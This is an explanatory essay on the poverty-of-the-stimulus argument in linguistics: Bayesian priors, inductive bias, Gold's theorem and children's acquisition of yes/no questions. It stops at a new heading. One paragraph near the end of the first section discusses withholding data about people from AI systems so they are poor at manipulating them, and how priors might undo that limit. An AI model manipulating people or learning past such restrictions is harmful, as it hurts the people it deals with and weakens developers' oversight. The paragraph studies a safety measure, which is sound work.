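# Poverty of the stimulus and strong priors: how much can be learned from little data

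## What it means for a prior to stand in for data

The poverty of the stimulus is the claim in linguistics that children come to know more about their language than they could have learned from the speech around them, so some of that knowledge must be innate. The American linguist Noam Chomsky coined the phrase in 1980 for an argument he had been making since the 1960s, and linguists still disagree about whether the argument works. Both sides now also argue about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, because these models learn a good deal of grammar from text without having it built in.

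A child has heard between 6 and 60 million words by age five, according to estimates collected in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026). At about that age, children process syntax much as adults do, according to studies cited in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, points out that even open-source language models routinely train on trillions of words, which is more than ten thousand times as much. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, attribute the difference to inductive biases, the factors that lead a learner to favour some solutions over others. These biases may well explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, since children also look at things, handle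 them and talk back, and a model that only reads text does none of this.

### Hypotheses, priors and likelihoods

*Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), uses the example of a drawer that holds five dice, with 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone takes one at random, keeps it hidden, rolls it twice and calls out a 7 and then an 11. The problem is to work out which die it is.

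The five possible answers make up the *hypothesis space*, the set of hypotheses that the learner can consider. The *prior* is the weight that each hypothesis has before the first roll, here one fifth. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. A 7 has probability 1/8 with the eight-sided die, 1/12 with the twelve-sided one, 1/20 with the twenty-sided one, and zero with the two smallest. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the *posterior*, the weight of each hypothesis after the data. After the 7, the eight-sided die leads with 15/31, ahead of 10/31 for the twelve-sided and 6/31 for the twenty-sided. The 11 then rules out the eight-sided die and leaves the twelve-sided one ahead of the twenty-sided by 25 to 9, because the twenty-sided die would produce these two rolls less often.

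Suppose the die in play had been a sixteen-sided one that the guesser did not know was in the drawer. The guesser could not have reached the right answer, however many rolls they saw. Leaving a hypothesis out amounts to giving it a prior of exactly zero, and no evidence can change a prior of zero, as Arbital's online explainer *Bayes' rule* notes.

*Inductive bias* is the broader term for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. A prior is one way to write down such a preference, by attaching numbers to a list of hypotheses, though real learners rarely carry such a list. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a learner who hears that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and has to guess another valid string. The learner might guess "3,4 -> 5" if it reasons along the number line, or "3,4 -> 3" if it prefers strings whose characters match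 the ones it has seen. Both ideas fit the single example perfectly, so the difference between the guesses comes entirely from the learner.

### Counting evidence in bits

When only two hypotheses are in play, or one hypothesis against all its rivals, it is easier to work with odds than with probabilities. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

P(H | D) / P(not-H | D) = [P(D | H) / P(D | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

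The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Orloff and Bloom apply this rule to a disease that 0.5% of people have, and a test that catches 99% of cases but also gives a positive result for 2% of healthy people. The prior odds of disease are 1 to 199, and a positive result has a Bayes factor of about 50, so the posterior odds are roughly 1 to 4. Although the positive result is strong evidence, the patient is still probably healthy because the disease is so rare.

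Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition and measures evidence in bits. An observation that provides one bit doubles the odds of a hypothesis against its alternatives, and one that favours it 4 to 1 provides two bits. The bits from separate observations add up only if the observations are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, so a second copy of the same recording adds no evidence.

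Suppose a learner considers 1,024 hypotheses equally likely, and one of them is true. The true hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 1,023, almost exactly ten bits short of even odds. If each observation favours it 4 to 1 over every rival, each supplies two bits, so five observations bring it to about even odds. If the same hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 3, a single observation takes it past even odds, to 4 to 3.

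| Observations so far | Odds after starting at 1 to 1,023 | Odds after starting at 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,023 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 | about 1 to 256 | 4 to 3 |
| 3 | about 1 to 16 | about 21 to 1 |
| 5 | about even | about 341 to 1 |

Starting at odds of 1 to 3 rather than 1 to 1,023 gives the learner an advantage of about 8.4 bits, or a little over four observations. The advantage is the same however sure the learner wants to be. Passing 99 to 1, for example, takes five observations from 1 to 3 and nine from 1 to 1,023. A good prior saves more observations when each one is less informative. If each carries only a thousandth of a bit, reaching even odds takes about 1,600 observations from 1 to 3 and about 10,000 from 1 to 1,023.

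If two hypotheses assign the same probability to everything the learner hears, the Bayes factor is 1, and even a million observations leave the odds unchanged. The learner's preference between them then depends entirely on the prior. Defenders of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument hold that children are very nearly in this position for certain rules of grammar.

### Why every learner needs a bias

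A learner needs some assumption beyond the data to draw conclusions about cases it has not seen. The philosopher David Hume identified this problem in 1739. When we expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did, we assume that the cases we have not seen resemble the ones we have. Logic alone cannot establish this assumption, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot establish it either, because any argument from experience depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reviews the replies philosophers have tried since, none of which has won general agreement.

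Machine learning has its own version in the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s. A learner has seen some items labelled "yes" or "no" and must guess the label of a new one. For every possible labelling that agrees with the data and marks the new item "yes", there is an otherwise identical one that marks it "no". Averaged over all labellings, every learner therefore gets half of the unseen cases right, however many examples it has had. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version for any number of labels. With ten labels, every algorithm is on average wrong nine times out of ten.

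A learner that treats all conceivable labellings as equally likely is about as close to unbiased as a learner can get, and it learns nothing about the cases it has not seen. The learner with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses could make progress only because its list of hypotheses, which was its bias, was so short. Children must therefore have an inductive bias, and so must any model that learns language. Sensible disagreement is about which bias children have and how they came by it.

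Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that people have read too much into the no free lunch theorems. Nearly all possible labellings are patternless, meaning that no program much shorter than the labelling itself could print it. (The length of the shortest such program is its *Kolmogorov complexity*.) But the data people care about have patterns and compress well. A learner that can represent many things but prefers simple ones might therefore do well in many domains, without a bias specialized to each. As evidence, the researchers rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into the shape of images and gave them to vision networks, which still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. They also found that language models prefer simple number sequences even before training, when their weights are random.

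This is a good reason to doubt that each new problem needs its own custom-built learner. It is much less clear that it helps explain how children learn language. A general preference for simplicity may eventually lead a learner to the right answer, but children get there within tens of millions of words. The preference could explain that only if it led learners early to the rules that human languages use.

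Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, draw a different but compatible lesson. They argue that a standard learning algorithm takes two inputs, the data and a model that represents a bias. Nobody can prove that the algorithm will do well whatever the world is like, but one can often prove that it does as well as possible relative to its model. Whether that is any good in practice depends on how well the model matches the world.

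### Strength, fit and origin

People often praise a learner for having "strong priors", but the phrase covers several properties that can occur separately. A prior is *strong* if it puts most of its weight on a few hypotheses. Its *fit* is the weight it gives to the true hypothesis.

In the earlier example with 1,024 hypotheses, a learner that spreads its weight evenly needs five observations to bring the true hypothesis to even odds. A learner that puts nearly all of its weight on four hypotheses, in equal shares, needs only one observation if the truth is among the four. If the truth is not among them and starts with, say, one part in 1,048,576 of the weight, the learner needs ten observations, twice as many as with even weights. The prior is equally strong in both cases. The learner with the bad prior may also not notice that anything is wrong, because most of its weight stays on four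 false hypotheses until about the tenth observation, and it can become very sure of one of them. Quick, confident learning is therefore evidence of a strong prior, but it is little evidence that the prior fits the truth until someone checks the answers.

There is a standard guarantee, which Goldblum and colleagues quote, that puts a price on poor fit. It concerns the gap between a hypothesis's error rate on the examples the learner has seen and its error rate on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ, that gap is no larger than

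√[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

where P(h) is the prior weight of the hypothesis and n is the number of examples. Suppose we want the gap to stay under ten percentage points. Each halving of P(h) then adds about 35 examples to what the guarantee requires. This is an upper limit, and a learner may get by with fewer, but the pattern is the same as with the odds: the cost grows with the logarithm of how improbable the truth seemed at the start. That is why a prior can be quite badly off and still recoverable, so long as it is not zero.

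Bayes' rule has no term for a prior's origin, so a prior of one quarter has the same effect whether it came from evolution, an engineer or earlier experience. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, show how interchangeable these sources can be in artificial networks. They trained 430 networks of four very different designs by *meta-learning*, which uses many small tasks to adjust a network's starting weights until they suit tasks of that kind. In one experiment, a network was given pictures of five labelled objects (red or blue, square or triangle, and so on) and had to infer the rule behind the labels. From random starting weights, the four designs averaged between about 64% and 72% correct after 200 rounds of adjustment. From meta-learned weights, they averaged between 82% and 86% after a single round, and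 most of the difference between designs had gone. The starting weights thus supplied a bias that one might have expected to come from the architecture. That bias was specific to a family of tasks, and networks of all four designs failed badly on problems far from those used in meta-learning.

A learner can even acquire its prior from the same data it is learning from. *Hierarchical Bayesian models*, which *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes, do this by learning which kinds of hypothesis tend to be true as well as which hypothesis is true now. Someone who has opened fifty drawers, and found that the dice within each drawer were all of one kind, needs to identify only one die from the fifty-first to infer what the rest are. Something similar may happen in children. Frank finds that they need far fewer exposures to learn a word as they get older, and "learning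 to learn" is one of the explanations he considers, along with better memory and faster processing. His evidence is the fit of a growth model, which does not show which explanation is right.

Where a prior comes from matters to linguists because they are arguing about innateness, and a child who learns quickly from a prior acquired at age two is no evidence for innate grammar. A learned prior also took earlier data to acquire, so how "little" data a learner needed depends on when one starts counting. A strong prior that turns out to be right is just lucky unless something explains the fit, such as natural selection, practice on similar problems, or structure that the new subject shares with an old one.

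How far a prior can stand in for data also matters in AI safety, where the aim is sometimes to limit what a system learns. Some proposals would keep data about people out of a system's training, in the hope that a system that knows little about people will be bad at manipulating them. How much protection this offers depends on how much the system could infer from a few stray facts. Its priors would come from physics, mathematics, or whatever else its developers let it study. If those priors happen to give reasonable weight to the truth about human beings, a handful of observations might teach it a lot, but if they don't, the same observations might leave it sure of something false.

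## The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, premise by premise

Chomsky's favourite example of the argument is the way English speakers turn statements into yes/no questions. He first discussed the rule in 1965, and by 1971 he was using it as evidence that part of our knowledge of grammar is innate. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, count eight or nine places where he wrote about it. They also complain that linguists seldom spell the argument out. They list thirteen separate claims that writers have mixed together under the one name, for example that children learn fast, that they hear a lot of slips of the tongue, and that nobody rewards them for good grammar. The version that people have argued about most has five steps:

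1. Children come to know a particular rule of their language.
2. The sentences they hear fit that rule, but also fit other rules.
3. Children reliably settle on the right rule all the same.
4. Something in children must therefore favour the right rule, and this bias is innate.
5. The bias is specific to language, and not part of how people learn in general.

Steps 1 to 3 are factual claims that researchers can check. *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2011) points out a gap in step 4. Steps 1 to 3 show at most that children have a bias by the time they learn the rule. To conclude that the bias is innate, researchers must also show that children could not have learned it earlier from other things they heard. Step 5 needs a separate argument, because a general habit of learning might favour the right rule just as well.

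### The rule for yes/no questions

English speakers form a yes/no question by moving an *auxiliary*, a verb such as "is", "can" or "has", to the front of the sentence. A child who hears many simple questions could conclude that the first auxiliary moves. The child could also conclude that the main clause's auxiliary moves, skipping any auxiliary in a clause inside the subject. When the statement has only one auxiliary, both rules produce the same question.

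| Statement | Question if the first auxiliary moves | Question if the main-clause auxiliary moves |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is hungry. | Is the dog hungry? | Is the dog hungry? |
| The dog that is barking is hungry. | Is the dog that barking is hungry? | Is the dog that is barking hungry? |

English speakers accept only the right-hand version of the second question. Linguists call the main-clause rule *structure-dependent* because speakers have to group words into phrases before applying it. "The dog that is barking" must count as a single unit, just as "the dog" does. The first-auxiliary rule requires only word order, which is why Chomsky thought it simpler. Crain and Nakayama (1987), in *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, add that phrases are hard to hear because listeners often miss the cues that mark where a phrase ends.

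Other wrong rules also fit the simple questions. Legate and Yang (2002), in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, mention moving the last auxiliary, or moving the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. Presumably no child has ever considered the prime-number rule, as one would expect if children have some bias.

Chomsky's explanation was that children cannot formulate the first-auxiliary rule. In a 1980 passage quoted by Perfors and colleagues, he suggested that the mind's notation for grammatical rules has no way to express "leftmost". This amounts to giving the rule a prior of exactly zero. A weaker assumption is enough for the argument, because a child who found the rule very improbable would behave in almost the same way. The difference would show up mainly in the mistakes children make.

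### What children say when they ask a complicated question

Crain and Nakayama wanted to know whether children go through a stage of using the first-auxiliary rule. They expected such a stage to be easy to detect. Children who make errors like "Who deaded my kitty cat?" often start at about three and continue until at least seven, mostly ignoring adults' corrections. A wrong rule for forming questions would probably last a while too.

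Thirty children took part in the experiment, aged from three years and two months to just under six. An experimenter would tell the child, "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy", and the child had to turn this into a question. The prompt contained both auxiliaries in their normal places, so the child could not tell from it which one to move. No child produced the question that the first-auxiliary rule would give, "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" The test also included a sentence for which moving the last auxiliary gives the wrong result, and the children did not follow that rule either.

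The children did make other mistakes. Perfors and colleagues give the example "Is the man who is hungry is ordering dinner?", where the child may have copied an auxiliary to the front without removing the original. Both auxiliaries in the statement are "is", so a listener cannot tell which one the child copied, and the mistake could come from either rule. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment on the children's errors and concluded that children only ever try structure-dependent rules.

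Later evidence is more mixed. In 2008 Ben Ambridge, Caroline Rowland and Julian Pine tested six- and seven-year-olds with auxiliaries other than "is". According to Perfors and colleagues, the children occasionally asked questions like "Can the boy who run fast can jump high?", as the first-auxiliary rule would produce. Pullum and Scholz mention a similar error from one of eleven Japanese teenagers who were learning English. A few errors do not show that anyone believes the wrong rule, and step 3 still holds if children end up with the right one. But the errors count against the idea that the human mind cannot represent the first-auxiliary rule at all, and they fit a low prior for that rule better than a prior of zero.

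The experiment also leaves open what sort of bias the children had. In a footnote, Crain and Nakayama report an alternative suggested by the psychologist Steven Pinker. A clause such as "who is watching Mickey Mouse" usually contains background information that the speaker takes for granted. A child who avoided moving words out of background information would ask the same questions as a child who followed the main-clause rule. Crain and Nakayama admit that their data cannot rule this out, but they suggest a test using sentences such as "Every boy who is tall is taught to play basketball", where the inner clause does not assume that anyone has mentioned particular boys. They did test a different account, that children base their rule on the meaning of the sentence's subject, and found that the children's rule ignored that meaning.

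### Whether children hear the decisive sentences

Step 2 holds only if children rarely or never hear questions like "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", which fit the main-clause rule but not the first-auxiliary rule. Chomsky claimed in 1980 that a person might go through much or all of life without encountering one. Pullum and Scholz objected that nobody had checked. They said a linguist making this argument must describe what the child knows, specify which sentences would teach it, argue that a child learning from data alone would need those sentences, and show that the child doesn't hear them but acquires the knowledge anyway.

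They started with the *Wall Street Journal*, because they had a searchable copy, and the fifteenth question they checked was decisive. Another early one was "Is what I'm doing in the shareholders' best interest?" About 1% of the first 500 questions were decisive. Because newspaper text is not what toddlers hear, they also looked at transcripts of adults talking to a girl called Nina. One recording, made when she was just over two, contained three decisive questions, including "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" A speaker who moved the first auxiliary would have said "Where was the other dolly that in here is?"

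Pullum and Scholz then estimated how many decisive questions a child hears by the age of three. They took their figures from Betty Hart and Todd Risley's study of 42 American children, and chose the group that heard the least speech, children in families on welfare.

- 10 million words, at 4 words per utterance, make 2.5 million utterances.
- About 30% of utterances are questions, which makes 750,000 questions.
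- If 1% of the questions are decisive, the child hears 7,500 of them.

Even if the 1% were ten times too high, the child would still hear 750. They asked why 750 would not be enough, and said defenders of the argument should answer with numbers.

Legate and Yang replied in the same volume of the journal. They pointed out that the recording of Nina contained more decisive questions than any of the other 55 in the collection. They counted such questions in all the recordings, and added the recordings of a boy, Adam.

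| Adult speech | Nina | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 46,499 | 20,372 |
| Questions | 20,651 | 8,889 |
| Decisive yes/no questions | 0 | 0 |
| Decisive questions with "what", "where" and so on | 14 | 4 |
| Decisive questions as a share of all sentences | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Some of these eighteen are doubtful. A child might understand "What's that you're drawing?" as having "what" for its subject, in which case no auxiliary has moved past anything. The yes/no questions that Chomsky had in mind also seem to be almost absent. In 2004, the psychologist Brian MacWhinney searched about three million utterances addressed to children and found only one such question.

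Legate and Yang then tried to estimate how many examples would be enough. They looked for another choice between two grammatical options that children settle at about the same age, and checked how often children hear the evidence for it. English-speaking children stop leaving out subjects (as in "want juice") at about three. Many linguists think the key evidence is sentences with an empty "there", such as "There is a cookie", because languages that let speakers drop subjects do not need such sentences. These made up about 1.2% of the adult sentences in a sample of 11,214. The evidence for a rule of Dutch and German word order, which children also learn at around three, is about as common. Decisive questions make up 0.03% of what Nina heard, so they are forty times rarer. (Legate and Yang print the figure 0.068%, but that is a share of questions only.) They conclude that children could not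 have learned the rule from the decisive questions.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than they seem to. At Nina's rate, a child who hears 2.5 million utterances hears about 750 decisive questions by the age of three, which was Pullum and Scholz's fallback estimate. At Adam's rate, the child hears about 490. The two sides disagree mainly about how much a child can learn from several hundred examples.

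An ideal learner could learn a lot from 750 examples. If the examples were independent and each supplied a tenth of a bit, together they would supply 75 bits. A rule that started at odds of a million to one against needs only about 20 bits to reach even odds. But children are not ideal learners, and they may miss much of what they hear. The comparison with dropped subjects has some force here, because at 1.2% the same child would hear about 30,000 sentences with an empty "there" before learning to use subjects consistently. If that takes 30,000 examples, 750 seems very few.

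I would not put much weight on the comparison, though, because it assumes that a child learns about as much from a sentence of one type as from a sentence of the other.

Children may also keep dropping subjects for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as the difficulty of producing long sentences. Nearly every English sentence children hear has a subject, as Legate and Yang themselves note, yet children are still slow to learn that subjects are required. Perfors and colleagues add that the comparison leaves out indirect evidence, which is everything else in the language that might point towards the right rule. It would be better to calculate how much input a given rule requires, and Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) describe a framework for predicting this.

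### From some bias to a bias for language

If children never heard a decisive question, they would need a bias towards structure-dependent rules, but they might have acquired it from the rest of the language. Perfors and colleagues tested whether this is possible in principle. They asked whether a learner who could represent grammars with and without nested phrases, and initially preferred neither, would find that ordinary speech to a child favours a grammar with them.

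Their data were the adult sentences in the Adam recordings. They replaced each word with its category, such as noun or auxiliary, so that the learner had only grammar to work out. They also removed ungrammatical sentences and some of the most complicated types, which left 21,671 sentences with 2,336 distinct patterns. They compared four types of grammar:

- *Context-free grammars* build sentences out of phrases that can contain other phrases.
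- *Regular grammars* build a sentence in one direction only, like a chain, and cannot nest phrases freely.
- A "flat" grammar simply lists all 2,336 patterns.
- A "one-state" grammar lets any category follow any other.

Each type of grammar started with the same prior. Within a type, simpler grammars had higher priors, and the likelihood measured how probable a grammar made the sentences Adam heard. The flat grammar fits the data perfectly but is enormously long. The one-state grammar is tiny, but it spreads its probability over so much nonsense that it makes the real sentences very improbable. A good grammar has to balance simplicity against fit to the data.

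The learner preferred a context-free grammar, and Perfors and colleagues report that a few hours of conversation could be enough for it to do so. This grammar allowed the correct form of complicated yes/no questions and excluded the incorrect one, although the data contained neither. The best regular grammars did not do this.

A toy example shows how a learner can form a question correctly without having heard one like it. From "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?", a learner can work out that a question consists of "is", a noun phrase and an adjective. From "The dog that is barking is hungry", the learner can work out that "the dog that is barking" is also a noun phrase. Together, these rules produce "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" They cannot produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", because "the dog that barking" is not a noun phrase.

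The result has limits, most of which Perfors and colleagues acknowledge. Their learner started with the word categories and the ability to represent nested phrases. They also did not show how a child would find the best grammar among all possible grammars. They wrote the context-free grammars by hand and improved them with a partial search, but searched more thoroughly for regular grammars. The uneven search is less of a problem than it seems, because finding a better context-free grammar would only have increased its advantage over the regular ones.

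Robert Berwick and Chomsky think that work of this kind answers the wrong question. According to Perfors and colleagues, they say that generative linguists (those in Chomsky's tradition) always assumed that sentences have nested phrases. They think linguists need to explain why the rules of grammar use those phrases. A child could know that "the dog that is barking" is a phrase and still form questions by moving the first auxiliary.

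Berwick and Chomsky developed this reply with Paul Pietroski and Beracah Yankama in 2011, emphasizing meaning. "Can eagles that fly eat?" means "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" and cannot mean "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", though that would also be a sensible question. Both readings would fit the same string of words, so a grammar that only separates good strings from bad ones does not explain why speakers get only the first.

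This is a fair criticism of what the model covers. Perfors and colleagues grant that their grammars do not relate questions to statements, but they expect that once a learner has the right phrases, any reasonable way of learning rules over them will produce structure-dependent rules. They may be partly right. In a context-free grammar, "can" attaches at the top of the question, beside the whole subject, and "fly" is embedded in that subject. A learner who combined meanings in the same order as phrases would connect "can" with "eat". But the learner would need to assume that meanings combine this way, and the model does not show where that assumption comes from. It might be innate and specific to language, or come from how people combine thoughts generally.

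It is widely accepted that children need some inductive bias, even by people who reject most of what Chomsky concluded from it. Pullum and Scholz call it a platitude that humans are born with some predisposition to learn language. Whether the bias includes innate knowledge of grammar is contested. Legate and Yang call innately guided learning "the only game in town", while Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014), in *Child language acquisition*, argue that innate universal grammar does not help to explain how children learn. The yes/no questions are good evidence that children are biased towards structure-dependent rules, but they do not settle this dispute, because Perfors and colleagues have shown that at least part of such a bias could come from ordinary speech.

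### Rules about what speakers cannot say

Linguists have many other examples, some harder to explain than yes/no questions. Three of the best known concern islands, binding and the contraction "wanna".

Some phrases are *islands*, meaning that a question word outside them cannot stand for something inside them. Speakers can ask "What did you hear that Jack bought?", but not "What did you hear the rumour that Jack bought?" It is easy to guess what the second question means, but "the rumour that Jack bought" is an island, so "what" cannot stand for the thing Jack bought.

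*Binding* principles restrict who a pronoun can refer to. In "When she came in, Anna was singing", "she" can be Anna, but in "She was singing when Anna came in", "she" has to be someone else. The pronoun comes before the name in both sentences, so word order alone cannot explain the difference.

*Wanna-contraction* is the shortening of "want to" to "wanna". "Who do you want to visit?" can become "Who do you wanna visit?", but for most speakers "Who do you want to win?" cannot become "Who do you wanna win?" The usual explanation is that "who" stands for the subject of "win", which would normally come between "want" and "to", as in "You want Anna to win", and that the empty place it leaves there blocks the contraction.

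In each pair, the child has to learn that a sentence is wrong, or that it lacks a meaning it might have had. Hearing more correct sentences does not directly show this. Pullum and Scholz set such cases aside as "stimulus absence" rather than stimulus poverty. They doubt that children start with very broad rules and then have to learn the exceptions. Children might instead learn constructions one at a time from examples, and never expect forms that nobody uses. Ambridge and colleagues also reject the innate explanations of islands and binding.

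The linguist Robert Freidin pointed out that the same difficulty affects yes/no questions. "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" shows a child that moving the main-clause auxiliary is allowed, but not that moving the first auxiliary is forbidden, since English might have allowed both. A child who heard all 7,500 of Pullum and Scholz's decisive questions would still have to infer from never hearing the other form that it is wrong.

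## Learning from what the data never contain

If a child never hears a form and infers that it is wrong, linguists call the form's absence *indirect negative evidence*. Ordinary *negative evidence* is a correction, such as a parent saying "we don't say it like that". Researchers generally think children get few corrections of their grammar and make little use of them.

Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, give an example of the problem this creates. English speakers can shorten the first "is" in "He is taller than she is", but not the last, so nobody says "He is taller than she's". Suppose a child decides that "is" can be shortened anywhere. Every shortened "is" the child hears fits that rule, so nothing in other people's speech contradicts it. Many linguists concluded that a child who adopted too broad a rule could never give it up,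 and that innate restrictions must stop children from adopting such rules.

### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold gave this worry a mathematical form in 1967. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains the proof and how people have misread it. Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. A learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from one language. They can come in any order and repeat, but each sentence of the language must appear at least once. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It succeeds if it eventually guesses right and never changes its guess after that. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed on every possible sequence from every language in the class.

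In one made-up class of languages, the languages differ only in how many times speakers can say "very" in "The dog is very hungry". Language 1 allows at most one "very", language 2 at most two, and so on without end. One more language has no limit. No learner can learn this class from examples alone.

To see why, imagine a hostile speaker who uses only sentences from language 1 until the learner guesses language 1. If the learner never does, it has failed to learn that language. If it does, the speaker adds the sentence with two "very"s and waits for the learner to guess language 2, then adds the one with three, and so on. A learner who can learn every limited language will keep changing its guess forever. The whole sequence contains every sentence of the unlimited language, so it is a proper sample of that language, yet the learner never settles on that language.

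Corrections would solve the problem. The learner could guess the unlimited language until someone rejected a sentence, and then guess the language whose limit is just below the length of the shortest rejected sentence. Removing the unlimited language from the class would also solve it, because the learner could then always guess the smallest language that fits what it has heard.

The proof therefore depends on which languages are in the class, not on how complicated each one is. It also applies to every possible learner, whatever its memory or biases, including one that uses indirect negative evidence. People who believed in innate grammar found this encouraging. They argued that since children learn their languages without corrections, something must limit which languages children consider.

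Johnson thinks this argument confuses two kinds of learning. Gold's learner has unlimited time but must find exactly the right language, whatever order the sentences come in. A child has only a few years, or about 4.3 million sentences on one estimate Johnson cites, but needs to cope only with normal speech and may end up with a slightly different grammar from its parents. Success at one kind of learning does not imply success at the other. The sequence of sentences that defeats a learner in Gold's proof has to be tailored to that learner's guesses, and parents do not choose their sentences that way.

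### Learners who assume the sentences are a fair sample

In 1969 the computer scientist James Horning showed that learners can escape Gold's result if sentences come from a grammar that uses each of its rules with a certain probability. The learner then only has to succeed with probability one, so it can ignore sequences that would practically never occur. Suppose speakers of the unlimited language use three or more "very"s in one sentence out of a hundred. The chance that a thousand sentences include none of these is about 1 in 23,000, so a learner who has heard none has good reason to prefer a language with a limit.

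Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi proved a much more general result in 2007, which they review with Hsu. Their ideal learner considers every computer program that could have produced the sentences it hears, and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length roughly halves a program's prior. The result builds on a theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978. At each step the learner gives a probability for the next symbol (0 or 1, if someone has coded the text in binary). Its error is the square of the difference between this probability and the true one. Added up over an infinite text, the expected total error is at most

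(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the language with the right probabilities.

The total is finite because the true program starts with a weight of about 2^−K. Whenever the learner predicts worse than the true program, the true program gains weight on average. Its weight can double only about K times before it reaches 1, which limits how many bad predictions the learner can make.

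Chater and Vitányi used this to put an upper bound on overgeneralization. At each word, their learner gives some probability to continuations that no grammatical sentence could have. Over an infinite text, the expected total of these probabilities is at most K / ln 2, or about 1.44 K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the language. If that program were a million bits long, the learner would make at most about 1.44 million ungrammatical guesses on average, even if nobody corrected it.

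This result refutes the claim that no learner can recover from an overgeneral rule without corrections. It is much less useful for explaining how children learn, partly because no computer can calculate the ideal learner's prior exactly. The limit also covers only the total number of errors, however early or late they occur. If 1.44 million errors were spread over the 30 million words that a young child might hear, there would be one in every 21 words. Finally, the learner only has to predict sentences well, which it could do without finding the grammar that people use.

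In 2010, Hsu and Chater tried to estimate how much input a learner needs to acquire particular rules. They compared pairs of grammars that differed only in whether they included a restriction, such as the one on shortening "is". Stating the restriction takes extra bits, but the grammar then predicts real sentences better, so each relevant sentence takes slightly fewer bits to encode. If the restriction added 100 bits and saved a fifth of a bit per relevant sentence, the savings would equal the added bits after 500 such sentences. For the disputed rules they examined, an ideal learner would need anywhere from a few months' worth of input to more than a lifetime's. The rules that require the most input are much better candidates for innate knowledge, unless children can learn them from other parts of the language.

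### The size principle

All these learners can reject a broad rule without hearing a mistake, because a broad rule spreads its probability over more forms. The same effect favored the twelve-sided die over the twenty-sided one in the earlier example.

Suppose a narrow rule allows 10 forms and a broad rule allows the same 10 and 90 more. A speaker picks forms at random from whichever rule is true. Any particular form in the narrow set then has probability 1/10 if the narrow rule is true and 1/100 if the broad one is. After three examples, all from the narrow set, the Bayes factor is

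(1/10)³ / (1/100)³ = 1,000

so the examples favour the narrow rule 1,000 to 1, or by about ten bits. In general, n examples favour the smaller set by the ratio of the two sizes raised to the power n. This is the *size principle*, which psychologists also use to explain how people can learn a word from three examples.

The calculation assumes *strong sampling*, in which the true rule determines which examples the learner gets. Under *weak sampling*, someone chooses the examples without regard to the rule, and the learner then finds out whether each one is correct. For example, a language student might pick three forms from a textbook and ask a native speaker whether each is acceptable. If all three belong to the narrow set, the speaker will answer "yes" three times whichever rule is true. The Bayes factor is then 1, so the student learns nothing about which rule is right. Under strong sampling,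 the same three forms would provide ten bits of evidence.

### How much silence is worth

A learner can use the same reasoning to decide how much to conclude from a missing form. If speakers would use the form once in 10,000 sentences, the chance that it is missing from n sentences is (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

| Sentences heard | Times the form should occur | Chance of never hearing it | Evidence that speakers don't use it |
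|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 1.4 bits |
| 100,000 | 10 | about 1 in 22,000 | 14 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | less than 1 in 10^43 | 144 bits |

This partly answers Freidin's point about yes/no questions. At Nina's rate, a child hears about 750 decisive questions by the age of three. If English allowed both rules and speakers used them equally often, each of those questions would supply one bit of evidence against the first-auxiliary rule, or about 750 bits in all. Even if speakers used the first-auxiliary rule only 1% of the time, its absence from all 750 questions would supply about 11 bits.

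Island constraints are harder to learn from absence, because it is difficult to say how often anyone would want to ask "What did you hear the rumour that Jack bought?" Suppose people would ask such questions once per million utterances, on average, if the grammar allowed them. A child who had heard 2.5 million utterances would still have an 8% chance of having heard none, so their absence would give the child less than four bits of evidence that they are ungrammatical. To use that evidence, the child would also need some idea of how often to expect such questions if they were allowed.

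### What "one" stands for

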